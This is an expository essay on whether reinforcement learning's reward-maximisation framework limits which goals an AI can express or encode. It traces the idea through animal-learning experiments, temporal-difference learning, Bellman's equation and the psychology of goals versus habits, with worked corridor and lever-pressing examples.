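# Whether reward-maximisation frameworks limit which AI goals can be represented

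## What reinforcement learning means by a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, called the reward, instead of being shown the right action. A learning method then adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time. Researchers have used this to make robots walk, to play board games and to fine-tune language models, the systems behind chatbots. The field treats an agent's goal as collecting as much reward as it can. Researchers disagree about whether every goal an AI system might have can be described this way, and much of the disagreement depends on what they mean by "goal" and "represent".

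### States, policies and returns

A rat starts in a corridor five squares long, three steps to the left of some cheese on the right-hand end square. In reinforcement learning, the rat is called the agent and everything it acts on is called the environment. At each step, the agent is in some state (here, the square it stands on) and takes an action, which is to move left, move right or stay put. It then receives a reward and enters its next state. The reward is 1 when the rat reaches the cheese, which ends the run, and 0 on every other step.

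This is a small Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of such problems. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. Here the square number is enough. It would not be enough if the cheese appeared only after the rat had touched the left-hand wall, because a rat on the middle square might or might not have touched it already.

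A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. One policy for the corridor is "always step right". Another has the rat toss a coin on every square, step right on heads and stay put on tails. The score for a whole run is the return. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, defines it as a sum of rewards in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

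$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

With γ = 0.9, the rat that always steps right collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. The coin-tossing rat's return depends on how the coin falls. If it throws three heads in a row, it also gets 0.81, but if it throws two tails along the way, it arrives on the fifth step and gets 0.9⁴, about 0.66. The average over all the ways the coin might fall is the expected return, which is the value of the policy from the starting square.

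We can calculate the coin policy's value by working backwards from the cheese, because a return equals the next reward plus γ times the return that follows. On the last square before the cheese, the rat has a half chance of a reward of 1 and a half chance of staying put, which is worth nine-tenths of that square's value. If $v_1$ is the value of that square, then $v_1 = 0.5 + 0.45\,v_1$, which gives 0.91. One square further back, neither outcome gives an immediate reward, so $v_2 = 0.45\,v_1 + 0.45\,v_2$, which gives 0.74. The same step gives 0.61 for the starting square, compared with 0.81 under "Always step right". "Always step right" is also the best possible policy, since the cheese is three squares away and can't be reached in fewer than three steps.

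Like the reward, the discount factor γ is part of the goal, and changing either can change which of the two policies ranks higher. Murphy says that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when a run might go on forever, and that it puts more weight on the near future. The discount factor can also be read as a 1 − γ chance that the run ends at the next step, so a γ of 0.9 suits an agent that expects to last about ten steps.

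| Scoring rule | "Always step right" | Coin toss (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the cheese, γ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| 1 at the cheese, no discount (γ = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 at the cheese, next reward only (γ = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| −1 for every step taken, no discount | −3 | −6 |

With no discount, the coin-tossing rat does as well as the other, because it reaches the cheese sooner or later and the delay doesn't reduce its reward. "Reach the cheese" and "reach the cheese quickly" are different goals. A designer who wants the rat to hurry has to add either a discount or a penalty for every step.

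### Sutton's hypothesis

The corridor task is easy to express as a reward. Richard Sutton, who began developing reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto in 1979, later made a claim about goals in general, called the reward hypothesis. He holds that everything we call a goal or a purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the total reward an agent can expect to collect over time, where reward is a "scalar signal". A scalar is a single number, so separate scores for, say, food and safety would count only if someone could combine them into one. As in the corridor, rewards add up over time, and a policy ranks higher if its average total is higher.

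Sutton's hypothesis is a claim about goals and does not depend on any algorithm. The name "reinforcement learning" covers both a problem (getting as much reward as possible from an environment one does not fully know) and many methods for solving it, and the hypothesis concerns the problem. A method that learns from trial and error, one that plans with a map of the corridor and one that breeds better policies by something like natural selection could all arrive at "always step right". If one of them failed, that would not be evidence against the hypothesis, and even if the hypothesis were false, all of them would still work for the goals that can be expressed as reward maximisation. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) accordingly lists the hypothesis among the assumptions that have shaped the field, along with the habits of modelling environments more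 than agents and of treating learning as finished once it has solved a task.

Sutton's claim also differs from the "reward is enough" hypothesis of David Silver and colleagues, who suggested in 2021 that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two and explains why Sutton's matters. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he was right, and if reward can capture every goal, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

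The words "well thought of" in the reward hypothesis could mean almost anything. Bowling and colleagues replace them with an exact test of whether some reward ranks policies just as the goal does, and they work out which goals pass. Sutton and Barto, by contrast, accept a looser answer. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of course slides, they ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

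Some of the confusion in this area comes from an everyday sense of "goal" that the field has never stopped using, in which a goal is something that can be reached and completed. A man making breakfast has the goals of getting to the refrigerator and then grasping a spoon, both of which serve his goal of feeding himself. Murphy describes a family of problems built on this sense, called goal-conditioned problems. In these, the goal is a particular state, the reward is 1 when the agent reaches that state and 0 otherwise, and the policy takes the chosen state as an extra input. The same trained rat could then head for the left-hand wall or for the cheese, depending on which the experimenter picked.

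In such a problem, "the goal" is the cheese square, but "the agent's goal" is to maximise the return, which the designer has defined in terms of that square. The coin-tossing rat eventually reaches the cheese, so it achieves its goal in the breakfast sense, but at γ = 0.9 its return is well below the maximum.

### Designer, behaviour and internal goal

The phrase "the agent's goal" is also ambiguous about where the goal is located. It can refer to what the agent's designer wants, to a pattern in what the agent does, or to something inside the agent.

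The designer's objective is what the person who builds or trains a system wants it to achieve, and the reward is a means of achieving it. Sutton and Barto repeat the usual advice that a goal should specify what to achieve, not how. A designer who rewards a chess program for capturing pieces may end up with a program that captures pieces but loses the game. Bowling and colleagues use "objective goals" for cases where the preferences belong to a designer and a separate agent does the learning, and "subjective goals" for cases where the preferences are the agent's own and it can work out the reward from what it observes.

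The pattern that behaviour fits is an observer's description of the rat as acting as if it were maximising something. Such descriptions are easy to find. A reward of 0 on every step makes all policies equally good, so any behaviour maximises it. Less trivially, if a lamp hangs over the cheese, a rat that always steps right fits "get to the cheese", "get to the lamp" and "get to the right-hand end" equally well.

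Bowling and colleagues also worry about defining goals by behaviour. If the goal is the policy "step right on every square", then stating the goal also states the solution, and an intelligent agent only has to carry it out. They start instead from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and leave the environment out of the statement of the goal. The agent then has to work out how to bring about the preferred history in this particular corridor. This seems to match what people usually mean by a goal. If someone turned the corridor round, the policy for reaching the cheese would become "always step left", but the goal would still be to get to the cheese.

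An internal goal is a state inside the agent that represents an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, start from a similar definition, which they take to be the common view in cognitive science and computer science. They distinguish goals from desires, which may have no effect on what one does, and from habits, which may be irrational. They emphasise that a goal combines with knowledge. Someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch, even if nobody has ever rewarded them for it.

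The definitions of state, policy and return do not require an agent to have an internal goal. By convention, the reward belongs to the environment because the agent cannot change it at will, and this holds even for an animal whose own brain computes the reward. The policy "always step right" is a table with four entries, one for each square before the last, and neither the cheese nor the reward appears in it. Murphy illustrates an alternative design, in which the agent keeps an internal goal and computes its own rewards by comparing its current state with that goal.

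All three can differ in one rat. Suppose the designer wants a rat that finds cheese wherever it lies, and trains it for a month with the cheese always at the right-hand end, under the lamp. The designer's objective is cheese-finding in general, but the rat's behaviour perfectly fits "get to the right-hand end". The rat may have an internal state that stands for the cheese, or one that stands for the lamp. It may instead have no state that stands for any outcome, only an association between each square and a step to the right. The rat would earn 0.81 with any of these internal arrangements.

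Then the experimenter moves the cheese to the left-hand wall and leaves the lamp where it was. A rat whose internal goal is cheese, and which can smell where the cheese is, turns round and collects a return of 1 on its first step. The rat that heads for the lamp and the rat that runs on associations both walk right and get a return of 0. So does a rat that wants the cheese but can't smell it and assumes it hasn't moved. This last rat has the internal goal the experimenter hoped for but a false belief about where the cheese is, and an observer could not tell it from the other two that walk right by watching its first few steps.

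### Two meanings of "represent"

To represent a goal can mean to state it in a formal language. The line "1 on entering the cheese square, 0 otherwise, γ = 0.9" does that for the corridor, and would do so even if no rat were ever put there. To represent a goal can also mean to encode it inside an agent, as a pattern of activity in a brain or neural network might stand for the cheese. A rat could encode a goal that nobody has written down as a reward, and perhaps one that nobody could write down that way.

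Abel and Ho treat a goal as a cognitive state. They also treat reward as a kind of syntax, a system of marks that gets its meaning from the preferences over behaviour it picks out. One can then ask which preferences reward can express, just as one can ask what a given logic can express, and this question has mathematical answers.

Those answers concern which goals a designer can write down as a reward. Even if no reward of a certain kind can express some goal, an agent trained on a different reward might still come to encode it. The rats under the lamp, for example, differed considerably in their internal workings despite earning exactly the same return. Likewise, even if reward can express every reasonable goal, an agent trained on the reward might encode some other goal, or none. Whether reward maximisation limits the goals that AI systems can have may therefore depend on whether we mean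 the goals designers can write down or the goals agents encode.

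## How animal learning theory shaped the idea of reward

Reinforcement learning took much of its vocabulary and several of its algorithms from twentieth-century experiments on how animals learn. Some critics think it also inherited the main limitation of that research, a reluctance to explain behaviour by what goes on inside the animal. But the idea of reward also came partly from engineering and economics, and those parts matter at least as much for which goals reward can express.

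### From puzzle boxes to Skinner boxes

In 1898 the American psychologist Edward Thorndike described what cats did when he shut them in wooden boxes with food visible outside. In one box, the cat had to press down a platform, pull a string and push a bar before the door would open. A cat new to the box clawed at everything until it happened on the right movements. As Thorndike repeated the trial, the cat's escape times fell, for example from 300 seconds to 6 or 7, and the useless movements dropped out. He thought the pleasure of getting out had gradually "stamped in" the successful movements.

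Thorndike later generalised this as the law of effect. If satisfaction closely follows an animal's response to a situation, the connection between the situation and the response grows stronger, and the animal becomes more likely to respond the same way next time. Discomfort weakens the connection. Reinforcement learning algorithms similarly try different actions, keep those with better consequences and tie each one to the situation in which it worked. But the connection Thorndike described is between seeing the string and clawing it. The food strengthens this connection but is not part of it. A cat that learned only in this way would have no internal goal, because nothing inside it would represent the food and guide the cat towards it.

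The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov found that animals also learn when their actions don't affect what they get. He started a metronome shortly before feeding a dog, and after several repetitions the dog salivated at the sound alone. Psychologists call this classical conditioning, and they call the kind Thorndike studied instrumental or operant conditioning. In a further experiment, Pavlov's assistant showed a black square to a dog already trained with the metronome, and followed the square with the metronome but no food. After ten such pairings the dog salivated at the square, although food had never followed it. The metronome had acquired some of food's ability to make the dog learn.

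Clark Hull tried to explain why food reinforces behaviour. In his 1943 theory, an animal has drives such as hunger and thirst, and an event that reduces a drive reinforces whatever the animal has just done. Hull multiplied the strength of a habit by the strength of the current drive, so a well-trained rat that had just eaten would do little. He also pooled the animal's needs into one general drive, an early case of using a single number to represent them all.

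B. F. Skinner saw little value in explaining behaviour by hidden quantities. He built a chamber, now usually called a Skinner box, in which a rat could press a lever freely and receive food according to a set rule, or schedule of reinforcement. He recorded how the rate of pressing changed with the schedule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, food is a reinforcer in the original sense only if presenting it makes a response more frequent. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the designer defines the reward in advance. If the designer sets it to 1 when a rat reaches the cheese and 0 otherwise, that is the reward even if no rat ever learns from it.

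### Learning from surprise

Experiments on "blocking" showed that animals don't always associate two events that repeatedly occur close together, as Pavlov's results might suggest they do. In one version, a rabbit hears a tone and then feels a puff of air in its eye, until it learns to close its inner eyelid at the tone. The experimenter then adds a light, so that tone and light both come before the puff. When the experimenter later presents the light alone, the rabbit hardly responds, even though the light has preceded many puffs. Rabbits trained with the tone and light together from the start do respond to the light.

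Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 by supposing that animals learn only when something surprises them. In their model each signal has an associative strength, V, and the animal's prediction is the sum of the strengths of all the signals present. After each trial, the strength of every signal present changes by

$$\Delta V = \alpha\,(R - V_{\text{total}})$$

where R is the size of the outcome (here, the puff) and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket is the prediction error, or what happened minus what the animal expected.

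Suppose R is 1 and α is 0.2. On the first trial with the tone alone, the prediction is 0, so the error is 1 and the tone gains 0.2. On the second trial the error is 0.8 and the tone gains 0.16. After twenty trials the tone's strength is 0.99. The tone then blocks learning about the light because it already predicts the outcome almost fully. When the experimenter adds the light, the error is only about 0.01 and the two signals split it, so the light never gets above 0.01 however long the training lasts. If a rabbit instead starts with both signals, the first error is 1 and each signal gains 0.2. The next error is 0.6 and each gains 0.12, and they level off at 0.5 each.

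The model doesn't require the rabbit to notice that the light is new or to reason about it, which appealed to psychologists who distrusted such explanations. But it does give the rabbit an expectation, which Thorndike's law did not include. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts the model among the earliest in reinforcement learning. Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had already published essentially the same rule in 1960 as a method for training adaptive circuits. Barto et al.'s *Learning and Sequential Decision Making* (1990) credits this parallel with starting a fruitful exchange between animal experimenters and algorithm designers.

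### The temporal-difference error

Machines that learn by trial and error are nearly as old as computers. Alan Turing sketched a "pleasure-pain system" in 1948, and in 1952 Claude Shannon demonstrated a mechanical mouse that found its way through a maze. By the 1960s, most researchers had turned to systems that learn from correct examples. From 1972 onwards, Harry Klopf argued that this work had lost something essential to animals, the drive to get some result from the environment. His ideas strongly influenced Sutton and Barto, who connected them with experiments on animal learning. In 1981 they published a model of classical conditioning in which the learner corrects its predictions from moment to moment instead of once per trial.

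The correction is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here V(s) is the learner's current estimate of the return from state s, r is the reward and γ is the discount factor. The learner adds αδ to V(s) after each step. Rescorla and Wagner compared a prediction with what had happened by the end of the trial. In temporal-difference learning, the learner instead compares it with the reward on the latest step plus the discounted prediction from the next state, and so corrects an earlier estimate using a later one. If γ is 0, the discounted prediction drops out and the error is the same as Rescorla and Wagner's, except that it applies to a single step.

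The corridor from the previous section shows the difference. The rat always steps right, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5 and all the estimates start at 0.

| Estimated value | Starting square | Middle square | Square beside the cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| After run 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| After many runs | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

On the first run, only the last step produces an error, because the reward arrives there. On the second run, the rat steps from the middle square to one that it now values at 0.5, which gives an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 even though the reward on that step is 0. The value spreads backwards by one square per run until the starting square reaches 0.81, the correct return. With γ at 0, the rat would learn a value only for the square beside the cheese.

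Pavlov's black square fits the same pattern. The metronome already has a high value, so when it follows the square, the error is positive and the dog learns without food. The Rescorla–Wagner model cannot explain this, because without food there is no outcome to predict. The temporal-difference model also predicted something nobody had tested when the model appeared, that if the new light begins earlier than the familiar tone, the tone will fail to block learning about the light and will itself lose strength. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham confirmed this in rabbits in 1987.

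### Where maximisation came from

None of these theories of animal learning requires an animal to maximise anything. Thorndike's law describes how some acts become more frequent, and the Rescorla–Wagner model describes how some predictions become more accurate. The idea of a best possible total came from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system to minimise or maximise some measure of its behaviour over time.

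In the 1950s Richard Bellman gave this problem the form that reinforcement learning still uses, including the Markov decision process. He showed that the best achievable return from a state, written V*, obeys the equation

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

where P is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For the rat on its starting square, stepping right is worth 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. Staying put is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, since the rat is then back where it was with one step lost, and stepping left is worth 0.66. The largest of the three is the value of the square.

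*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) treats dynamic programming, which was Bellman's method, and reinforcement learning as two ways to solve Bellman's equation. Dynamic programming requires full knowledge of the rewards and probabilities and updates every state in each sweep. A reinforcement learner works from the steps it takes and updates only the states it visits. Chris Watkins brought the two traditions fully together in 1989 with the Q-learning algorithm, which applies a temporal-difference error to the maximum in Bellman's equation.

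In economics, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that someone whose preferences among gambles meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising the average of a single number, called utility. Sutton's reward hypothesis is much closer to this result than to anything in Thorndike. Rawat points out that economists mostly try to recover people's objectives from data, while control engineers typically take the objective as given and look for the best policy. Reinforcement learning followed the engineers, in that its designers usually start from a reward and can easily skip the question of whether a reward can capture what they want.

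### Strengthening is not maximising

It is tempting to think that an animal that repeats whatever has paid off must end up maximising its pay-off. Richard Herrnstein, who had studied under Skinner, found a regularity that shows otherwise. In 1961 he reported that pigeons with two keys to peck divide their pecks in the same proportion as the food they get from each:

$$\frac{B_1}{B_1+B_2} = \frac{R_1}{R_1+R_2}$$

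Under the matching law, a pigeon divides its pecks between two keys in proportion to the food it gets from each. Herrnstein's keys made food available after unpredictable delays, and on such schedules matching comes close to maximising the food a pigeon gets. Distinguishing matching from maximising therefore requires a different experimental setup.

Suppose a rat makes 60 presses a minute on two levers. The timer lever makes one pellet available every minute and holds it until the rat next presses. The work lever releases one pellet per 20 presses on average. The rat gets the most food by pressing the timer lever once a minute, just after the pellet becomes available, and making the other 59 presses on the work lever. That gives 1 + 2.95 = 3.95 pellets a minute. A rat that follows Herrnstein's matching law instead divides its presses in the same proportion as the food it gets from each lever.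 It makes 20 presses a minute on the timer lever for 1 pellet and 40 on the work lever for 2, a total of 3 pellets a minute.

A rat will match if it drifts towards whichever lever has yielded more pellets per press. If it pressed the timer lever less often, that lever would yield more per press than the other, and the rat would drift back. It settles where both levers yield 1 pellet per 20 presses, even though 19 of its 20 presses on the timer lever gain it nothing. The rat is comparing averages, but to maximise its food it would have to consider what one more press would add. Herrnstein and Gene Heyman tested pigeons on a similar mixture of schedules in 1979, and the birds roughly matched, getting less food than they could have.

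The birds may have been maximising something other than food, perhaps food minus the effort of switching keys. But some reward can be found to fit almost any behaviour, so defending maximisation this way requires independent evidence of what the birds value. In any case, the law of effect describes a process that changes behaviour, and nothing guarantees that the resulting behaviour meets the standard of maximum return.

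### What behaviourists thought about the mind

"Behaviourism" covers several doctrines, and the case against reinforcement learning depends on which one its critics have in mind.

John Locke and David Hume held that a mind gains knowledge by linking experiences and ideas that occur together. This theory of learning, called associationism, is older than behaviourism and is compatible with a rich inner life, because the things it links are mental. Behaviourist psychologists kept the links but replaced the experiences with physical stimuli and the ideas with observable responses.

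John Watson, who launched behaviourism in 1913, wanted psychology to be a purely objective natural science that predicts and controls behaviour. He held that beliefs and desires are private and so have no part in the science, a view philosophers call methodological behaviourism. Skinner's radical behaviourism, by contrast, accepted that private thoughts exist and treated them as covert behaviour that conditioning can shape like any other. His objection to inner states was "not that they do not exist, but that they are not relevant" to explaining what an animal does. If thinking is itself behaviour, then explaining an action by a thought leaves the thought unexplained, and one eventually has to turn to the environment and the animal's history.

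According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the behaviourists Hull and Edward Tolman both disagreed with much of what Skinner said about inner causes, and Tolman credited his rats with something like maps of their mazes. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has recently used "behaviourist" in a different sense, for rewards computed only from visible actions and the state of the world.

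### The argument from inheritance

Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, argue that each major approach to AI inherited a flaw from the psychological theory behind it. For reinforcement learning, their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Behaviourists treated the learner as a black box and deliberately left internal representations out of their theory.
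2. Reinforcement learning has the same structure as behaviourist conditioning: an agent acts, receives rewards or punishments and adjusts its behaviour.
3. With the structure came the omission. Inside the agent are parameters tuned to produce the right outputs, with no structured understanding of why actions lead to outcomes.
4. Reinforcement learning is therefore indifferent to how an agent organises what it knows, and cannot tell an agent that has learned the rules from one that has memorised the answers.

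They focus on compositional reasoning, the ability to recombine familiar parts in new ways, and do not discuss which goals reward can express. But an internal goal is a piece of internal structure, so if the argument works, it should apply to goals too.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, reaches a similar conclusion by examining Silver and colleagues' claim that reward maximisation explains intelligence. Silver and colleagues had anticipated the comparison with behaviourism, and replied that reinforcement learning allows an agent to build and use internal state. Glukhov answers that Skinner allowed this too, but explained behaviour by an organism's history and genes. Glukhov thinks Silver and colleagues give reward the same explanatory role.

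Glukhov also traces the idea to a second ancestor, *Homo economicus*, the imaginary person who always pursues wealth efficiently. John Stuart Mill, who described this character, meant it to cover only those parts of social life that result from the pursuit of wealth. Glukhov argues that the character fails to explain behaviour even there. A typical innovator can expect little or no financial gain, since most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, yet people still innovate. Adding "personal fulfilment" to the reward makes it hard to say what the innovator is maximising, or how they could know they were maximising it.

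Glukhov himself says that behaviourists accepted many kinds of reward, while *Homo economicus* pursues only one thing. If he is right, the insistence on a single number comes more from economics than from Skinner. It is also the part of the framework most likely to restrict what a designer can specify. The omission of internal structure would matter for the separate question of what an agent encodes.

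### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of Watson and, with qualifications, of Skinner. It is not true of the associationists or of Hull, whose theory treated drives and habits as unobserved quantities inside the animal.

The second premise is only partly right. Glukhov maps stimuli to states and responses to actions, but a Markov state, unlike a stimulus, must include any memory the task requires. Behaviourist conditioning also has no counterpart to Bellman's maximum, as the pigeons' matching behaviour shows.

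The main problem is the third premise. Skinner claimed that behaviour can be explained by its history, without appeal to inner states. The definitions of state, reward and return don't include this claim. They specify how to score an agent but not what happens inside it, just as the rules of chess specify who has won but not how the players think. Leaving inner states out of the definitions doesn't imply that agents lack them.

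Most reinforcement learning methods give the agent substantial internal structure. The temporal-difference error is the difference between two of the agent's own predictions. Model-based methods also give the agent a model of its environment, which it can use to work out the consequences of actions it has never tried. An early example is STeLLA, a trial-and-error learner with an internal model of the world, which John Andreae began describing in 1963.

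However, a value of 0.81 for the starting square is an estimate of future reward and does not represent cheese. Two rats could hold the same values for every square while one expected cheese at the end and the other expected water. Value functions therefore show that reinforcement learning agents have internal states, but not that they have internal goals. Eponon and colleagues' narrower claim, that representational structure is not a "first-class object" of the theory, still holds. The framework permits an agent to have internal goals but does not require or describe them.

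In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) gives a different reason to doubt that a simple learning rule must produce a simple learner. He argues that recent AI supports a modest form of associationism. Associationists claimed that one gradual, error-correcting process could underlie very different kinds of learning, and the training of deep neural networks now bears this out across vision, language and games. In each case, gradient descent repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Even chess, where the only raw signal is a win or a loss at the end, becomes manageable to learn when temporal-difference methods turn the task into a series of predictions to correct.

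But Rothschild also thinks that this success depends on architectures the associationists did not foresee. Some vision networks are built to process every small patch of an image in the same way, and language models use attention mechanisms that relate the words in a text to one another. He distinguishes the slow process of training from what the trained network does afterwards, which can look much more like reasoning than conditioning. If so, one cannot infer how a trained system is organised from the simplicity of the rule that trained it. Rothschild's conclusions about human learning depend on AI being a good model of it, but this point about AI systems does not.

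Eponon and colleagues would say that such systems reason well only because engineers have added corrections such as step-by-step prompting, and that the basic architecture still does not guarantee systematic reasoning. They cite neural networks' persistent difficulty with ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. That evidence is now weaker, since recent models, starting with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, have scored highly on the original version of the benchmark. Their philosophical point may stand, because high scores do not show that the architecture guarantees systematic reasoning. But the scores do count against treating the lack of a guarantee as a limit on what trained systems can do.

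### What an origin can prove

The history of an idea can explain what researchers chose to study. Psychologists who controlled an animal's surroundings and recorded its responses may have passed on the habit of modelling environments more carefully than agents, which Abel and colleagues criticise. History also helps clarify the word "reward", whose meaning has changed since Thorndike's day.

The history of a formalism cannot show what it is able to express. Suppose a tone or a light alone predicts a puff of air, but the two together predict no puff. The Rescorla–Wagner model cannot learn this if its only signals are the tone and the light, because each would need a strength of 1 and their sum would have to be 0. Widrow and Hoff's rule, which came from electrical engineering, has the same limit because it also adds the strengths of its signals. Adding a third signal for "tone and light together"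 removes the limit in both cases.

If some goals cannot be written as the maximisation of expected return, the cause will be the use of a single number, the way rewards are added up, or the limits on what each reward can depend on. These features came mainly from Bellman and the utility theorists, so an objection to Skinner does not apply to them.

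## How psychologists tell a goal from a habit

A rat that runs down a corridor because it expects cheese behaves the same as one that runs from habit, as long as the cheese stays in the same place and the rat stays hungry. Since about 1930, psychologists have tried to tell the two apart by changing something about the food and watching what the animal does before it can learn anything new from its own actions. These experiments later provided evidence for a distinction between two kinds of reinforcement learning.

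### Learning a maze without food

In the early twentieth century, most learning theorists thought that a rat learns a maze by connecting what it senses at each point with what it does there. Supporters of this stimulus-response theory liked to compare the brain to a telephone switchboard (Dolan and Dayan, 2013, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*). Edward Tolman thought that rats instead learned the layout of the maze, forming what he called a cognitive map.

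Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known test of this in 1930, using a maze of fourteen T-shaped junctions. According to *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques* (Ormrod, 2008), one group of rats found food at the end every day, another never did, and a third found food only from the eleventh day on. Once food appeared, the third group caught up with the always-fed rats almost at once and then made slightly fewer errors. If food strengthens correct turns, these late-fed rats should have begun learning on the eleventh day and improved as gradually as the always-fed rats had. They had apparently learned the maze during the ten days without food but had no reason to hurry through it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

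A basic temporal-difference learner would have been much slower. It would need about fourteen runs with food before the food affected its first turn, because its values spread back only one step per run. A rat with a map only has to learn that there is now food at the end.

Behaviourists had replies to this. Even the rats that never found food improved somewhat, and *Tell me why*, an article on memory, suggests that getting out of the maze was a small reward. If so, all the rats may have formed habits of turning the right way, and the food may only have made the late-fed rats keener to use them. Hull's theory of habits and drives could be extended to allow such a sudden improvement. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks. He criticised the common claims that these experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary for learning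 and that a cognitive map is the only possible explanation.

Another of Tolman's famous results now looks doubtful. In 1946 he and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a roundabout path, then blocked the path and offered them 18 other alleys. The alley the rats chose most often led roughly straight to where the food had been, as if they had worked out a shortcut. But the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so the rats could have been heading for the lamp. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis published in 2026, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. Historians also disagree about what Tolman was claiming. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that later psychologists misread his 1948 paper on cognitive maps as a rejection of behaviourism.

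To show that an animal has a goal, an experimenter has to connect what it knows with what it wants. Showing that rats have maps would not be enough, because a rat could know every turn of a maze and want nothing in it.

### Belief and desire

Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine set out two criteria for telling a goal-directed action from a habit, in work that includes *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (1994). An action is goal-directed if it depends both on whether it causes the outcome and on how much the animal currently values that outcome. *Actions and Habits* (2018) calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. A rat that meets both presses a lever because it wants food and believes that pressing produces food. A habit fails at least one of them, because the sight of the lever is enough to trigger it.

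To test for the belief, an experimenter first trains a rat to press a lever for food, then starts delivering food just as often when the rat doesn't press. Food still follows the rat's presses as often as before, so under Thorndike's law the connection between lever and pressing should stay strong. But Dolan and Dayan explain that a goal-directed animal will press less, because pressing no longer makes food more likely.

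Wayne Hershberger showed in 1986 that an animal can want food and still fail this criterion. He rigged a food bowl so that it moved away from a chick twice as fast as the chick approached, and came closer twice as fast as the chick retreated. The chicks could eat only by walking away from the bowl, but they kept chasing it. They evidently wanted the food, but the sight of the bowl made them approach regardless of whether approaching got them the food, much as Pavlov's metronome made his dogs salivate.

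### Spoiling the food

Testing for the desire is harder, since the experimenter has to change how much the animal values the food without letting it learn anything new about the lever. Christopher Adams and Dickinson did this in 1981 with hungry rats they had trained to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They gave the rats pellets without any pressing and injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. One group got the injections with the pellets, and over several pairings these rats came to eat fewer pellets. Another group got pellets and injections at separate times and kept its appetite for them. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced pellets.

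The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed the lever less than the others. Pressing had never produced a pellet they disliked, so no bad consequence could have weakened it directly. They seem to have learned separately that pressing produces these pellets and that the pellets are now unpleasant, and then combined the two. Psychologists call this procedure outcome devaluation.

The experimenters withhold the pellets during the test, a condition called extinction, because a rat that received them could learn to stop pressing by trial and error. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports an example of such learning. Rats that no longer liked the food pressed as much as other rats while no food came. When pressing produced food again, those that had received only a saline injection pressed less.

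A test with two levers can show whether an animal that has been ill, or has just eaten, presses less for one food in particular or less at everything. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned that each lever produced a different food, then ate their fill of one of the foods. For the next five minutes neither lever produced anything, and all three groups of rats, whatever drug treatment they had received, pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten. A general loss of appetite would have reduced pressing on both levers.

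Rats don't always pass the test. Adams reported in 1982 that rats pressed less for spoiled pellets if they had earned 100 of them in training, but not if they had earned 500. So pressing apparently begins as a goal-directed action and becomes a habit with practice. Rats also form habits faster when food becomes available after unpredictable delays, as on Herrnstein's keys, than when it depends on the number of presses. One explanation is that pressing faster on the delay schedule hardly increases the food, so the rat gets little evidence that its pressing matters.

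### Stored values and predicted outcomes

Reinforcement learning offers a simple account of why one rat would stop pressing and another would keep going. Suppose each press yields a pellet worth 1, and not pressing is worth 0.

A model-free learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it by the prediction error after each attempt. After enough presses, its value for pressing is 1, but it stores no record of which reward produced that value.

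A model-based learner stores the consequence of the action and the value of that consequence separately, and combines them when it has to choose:

$$Q(\text{press}) = P(\text{pellet} \mid \text{press}) \times R(\text{pellet}) = 1 \times 1 = 1$$

Q is the value of an action, P is the probability that pressing yields a pellet, and R is what the pellet is worth. Both learners press.

Now suppose the pellets make the rat ill somewhere away from the lever, so that a pellet is now worth −1. The model-based learner changes R(pellet) and computes the value of pressing as 1 × −1 = −1. Since doing nothing is worth 0, it stops pressing. The model-free learner hasn't pressed the lever in the meantime, so it has had no prediction error for pressing. Its stored value for pressing is still 1, so it continues to press.

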